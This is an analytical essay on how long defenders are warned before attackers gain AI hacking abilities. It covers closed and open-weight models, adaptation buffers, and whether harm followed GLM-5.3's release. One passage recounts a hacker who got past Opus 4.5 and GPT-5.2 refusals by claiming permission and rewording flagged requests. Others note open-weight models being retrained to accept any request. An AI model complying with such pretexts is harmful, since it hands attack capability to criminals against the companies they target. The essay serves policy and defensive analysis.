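Disclosure is the better start date for everyone except the developer, which can use the weeks between discovery and disclosure to protect the weights and build classifiers. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer that tests poorly may not discover a dangerous ability until the public has the model. There is then no warning window, since attackers may find the ability before the developer does.

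Telling a government about a dangerous capability starts the warning window only for systems that officials run or can order others to fix. Pilz and colleagues want governments to set up ways to receive this information so that preparation can begin sooner.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) describes an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen society's defences. The buffer begins once there is a clear forecast of the ability, sometimes before any model has it, and ends when the ability is widely available.

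Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. A policy can target the most advanced models of the day, which always need enormous resources, or a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. Building a model with that fixed ability takes fewer resources over time. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She does support short delays, because they leave more time to adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines that adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability that has spread to a given extent.

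In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so. The laboratory trial that summer found little measurable benefit to novices, so her start date may have been early. Starting early does little harm in biology, because two of the measures she suggests, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring, also help against natural outbreaks.

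A forecast is less useful for repairing software. It can lead a company to update its systems faster, but Mozilla can't use it to identify which 271 flaws to fix. Defenders need the model itself for that. The "preparation time" that UK AISI describes is also for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems. If the warning window starts when defenders get access, the window for exploit-building opened on 7 April for Project Glasswing's partners and later, or never, for other defenders.

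In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration proposed a more systematic forecast in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency suggested using tests of leading closed models as a "leading indicator" of what open models would be able to do, because open models were likely to gain similar abilities "within months or years".

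The organisations that advised NTIA disagreed about how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI counted about 28 months between GPT-2 and a comparable open model, but only eight between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Meta replied that nobody could give a general figure.

Closed models did indicate what was coming in hacking, but a government that had planned for 18 months of warning would have had less than six before GLM-5.3. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group, told NTIA that the best way to estimate the interval might be to ask developers about their models' performance and release plans, though developers might be neither willing nor obliged to answer.

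For most defenders, the warning window therefore opens with the first public notice specific enough to act on. The public release date is a fallback for models such as Opus 4.6, whose developers gave no separate warning. Using it for the other models would have opened the window 63 days too late for Mythos Preview's ability and 27 days too late for Astra's.

### When the warning ends

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone must train their own model, then drop the assumption because publishing weights spreads an ability immediately and irreversibly. Z.AI roughly fits their middle company. Once it had trained GLM-5.3 and published the weights, an individual no longer had to wait for training to become cheap and needed only enough hardware to run the model.

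Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks the end of monitoring matters more than any single advance in ability. He argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used closed models had to keep creating fake accounts and talk the models into helping. Even if they succeeded, the provider kept a record that could later reveal their methods and targets. He thinks this risk had kept many attackers from using AI agents seriously. GLM-5.2 removed the risk in June 2026, because a group could run the model privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips and easily retrain it to accept any request.

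The argument depends on how much the records had deterred attackers, and there is evidence that some were undeterred. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren describes the hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a breach of policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and got what he wanted.

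He also carelessly edited his résumé on the hacked computer from which he launched his attacks, so OALABS, the research group that examined his files, learned his full name and location. A professional group has more to lose and may well behave as Saxe expects. But the state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025 also accepted the risk, so the records did not deter every serious attacker.

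Private use also has practical obstacles. A reader of Saxe's essay replied that large models are still hard to set up, and that renting one from another company brings back the risk of monitoring. Saxe expects criminals to solve this by selling each other access to open-weight models, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords. If he is right, the date of affordable use depends less on the price of chips than on when such a service opens. That date matters most for fraud against individuals, because each victim brings in little money and the attacker needs many conversations.

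GLM-5.2 made only some kinds of attack available. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at about half the running cost. CAISI put the model's hacking ability closer to that of Opus 4.6, and it never reached the highest level of success in Japan AISI's exploit tests. Saxe's date of 16 June therefore suits attacks that chain together routine steps, while the date for building advanced exploits is 28 August.

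Even a well-chosen weights date can be too late. Toner worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.AI came close to demonstrating this when it produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2.

Observed harm is a poor end date for planning, because by then the warning has failed to prevent it. It is still the best evidence of whether a capability was as dangerous as people feared.

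### Whether harm followed GLM-5.3

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". A week later, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, looked at the same model and saw little public evidence that much had changed. Both could be right, because Fasano and colleagues were asking about availability, while Lambert was asking about damage.

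Lambert had long been sceptical of alarm about open weights. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that the case of an open model as capable as Mythos was more nuanced than earlier scares. By 6 October he thought that even an accidental release of the Mythos weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a completely new level of risk. He also said that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

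Lambert later collected some of those warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). On 10 April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, because attackers would have previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning the most reasonable of the three.

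OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a milder prediction on 17 August, writing that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Lambert expected something similar, so they mostly disagree about how bad an acceleration would be. The same article suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to run code of its choice in ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 later succeeded at this.

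Lambert wrote his October essay 39 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Suppose the model led to r serious attacks a year on average, at random times, and that each became public immediately. The chance of seeing none in 39 days would be

e^(−39r/365)

The chance of silence is 65% with four attacks a year, 28% with one a month and 0.4% with one a week. The quiet period was therefore good evidence against the stream of obvious disasters that some of the warnings had led people to expect, but only weak evidence against a handful of serious attacks a year.

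Attacks also take time to prepare, discover and publicise. Anthropic published its account of the 2025 spying campaign about two months after detecting it. With the same delay, an attack detected on the day of GLM-5.3's release would have become public in late October. Ransomware groups choose when to name their victims. *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that a group called n0n broke into port authorities and shipping companies through their IT supplier. The group listed the victims publicly on 12 October, some time after the break-ins.

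September is also an imperfect guide to what an open-weight Mythos would have done in April, because by then defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find flaws and had fixed some of them. If those repairs kept attacks down, the quiet weeks are evidence that the head start worked. A release in April would have given attackers the model before any of that work. It would also have given every defender the model on the same day, including those outside Glasswing, which could have offset some of the attackers' advantage.

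Later in October, a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, including one in GitLab, a service for managing code, and a set known as PHP2Shell, led people to speak of "Black October". On 25 October, in the Interconnects podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong. Five days later Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He expected an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He thought the word suited people who, like him, had expected a difficult period, but understated the trouble for those who had not. The trouble had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital services, and he accepted that this could change.

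The disclosures were a reason for concern but did not show that attackers were doing more damage. Defenders often find and report these flaws, so the number of disclosures rises when they look harder. Disclosure can also make a flaw more dangerous, because attackers then know where to look. Lambert makes the related point that an attacker with Epoch AI's working Firefox exploit would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

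A count of disclosed flaws is more informative when paired with the share that attackers exploit. In an invented example, researchers record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years. Nearly all the additional flaws lead to no known attack, but the number exploited doubles from 500 to 1,000. If the additional flaws were all obscure ones that attackers ignored, the share would fall.

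Even the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm, since one flaw can affect a single company or thousands. The number also leaves out attacks nobody has noticed, and attackers may start exploiting a flaw long after it becomes public.

Attackers did use some of the flaws disclosed in October. Cimpanu reported on 23 October that they had begun exploiting PHP2Shell. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used AI to help combine the flaws and took full control of 25 servers. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to exploit systems at the edge of company networks and steal data. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations, and people approved the AI's steps.

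Brockman and Saxe had predicted these kinds of attack, which make "more or less fine" harder to defend than it was on 6 October. But investigators would have to show that an attacker used GLM-5.3, and could not have done as well with an older or closed model, before they could blame it for an attack. Lambert is similarly cautious about a suspected theft of billions at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because that industry has suffered large thefts for years. The attacks reported by the end of October looked more like an acceleration than the disaster Wiblin had described.

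### A state, a criminal group and a novice

Attackers gain access at different times, and defenders learn of the danger at different times, so the warning window depends on both:

window = T_access(attacker) − T_known(defender)

For the ability to build exploits unaided, a defender who read Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 had the following warning.

| Attacker | Earliest likely access | Days after 7 April |
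|---|---|---|
| A state able to defeat strong safeguards | 9 June, through Fable 5 | 63 |
| A criminal group with hacking skills and suitable hardware | 28 August, through GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| A novice who needs the model to run the whole attack | Not yet by 29 October | More than 205 |

The state's 63 days are based on the assumption that it got past Fable 5's safeguards on the first day, which nobody has shown. It might have needed much longer, or succeeded sooner by using GPT-5.5 or stealing a model's weights. The novice's date depends on Irregular's tests, in which GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 full attack scenarios, as AsiaOne reported on 29 October. A novice who happened to choose an easy target could have succeeded earlier.

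This order does not hold for every ability. The hacker in Uren's account had little evident skill, but OALABS found that vague requests were enough to get Claude to look for weaknesses, write the exploit code and collect the data. He lacked only expertise, and the models supplied it once he claimed to have permission. He therefore got useful hacking ability from closed models before many criminals with more skill would have felt safe using them.

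Uren expects open-weight models to help experts first, because in June 2026 they could speed up an expert's work but not carry out a whole campaign alone. Novices gain an ability early when a capable closed model has weak safeguards, and later when the only unguarded model still needs an expert to direct it. Stronger safeguards on closed models can therefore lengthen the warning before novices gain that ability, even if those safeguards barely delay a state.

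In biology, the date when a model can help novices matters most. A state with its own weapons scientists may need little help from a chatbot, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern people with basic training. The laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, so the warning window for them may still be open.

Defenders differ as much as attackers do, and how much warning they get depends on when they first take notice. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated AI-assisted attacks. A company that first took notice at that point had about two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, less than half as long as readers of Anthropic's April announcement.

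Notice also helps defenders less if they lack the tools to act on it. Glasswing's partners could search their software with Mythos Preview from 7 April. A volunteer open-source maintainer outside any vetted programme had the same 143 days' notice but could not use Mythos Preview, and Fable 5's classifiers blocked much security work. For that volunteer, the first unrestricted model of comparable skill may have been GLM-5.3, which attackers could download on the same day. For this reason, Saxe wants the best models to reach many more defenders, even if some attackers get access too. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits took a step in that direction in June with Patch the Planet, a programme that helps open-source maintainers improve their software's security.
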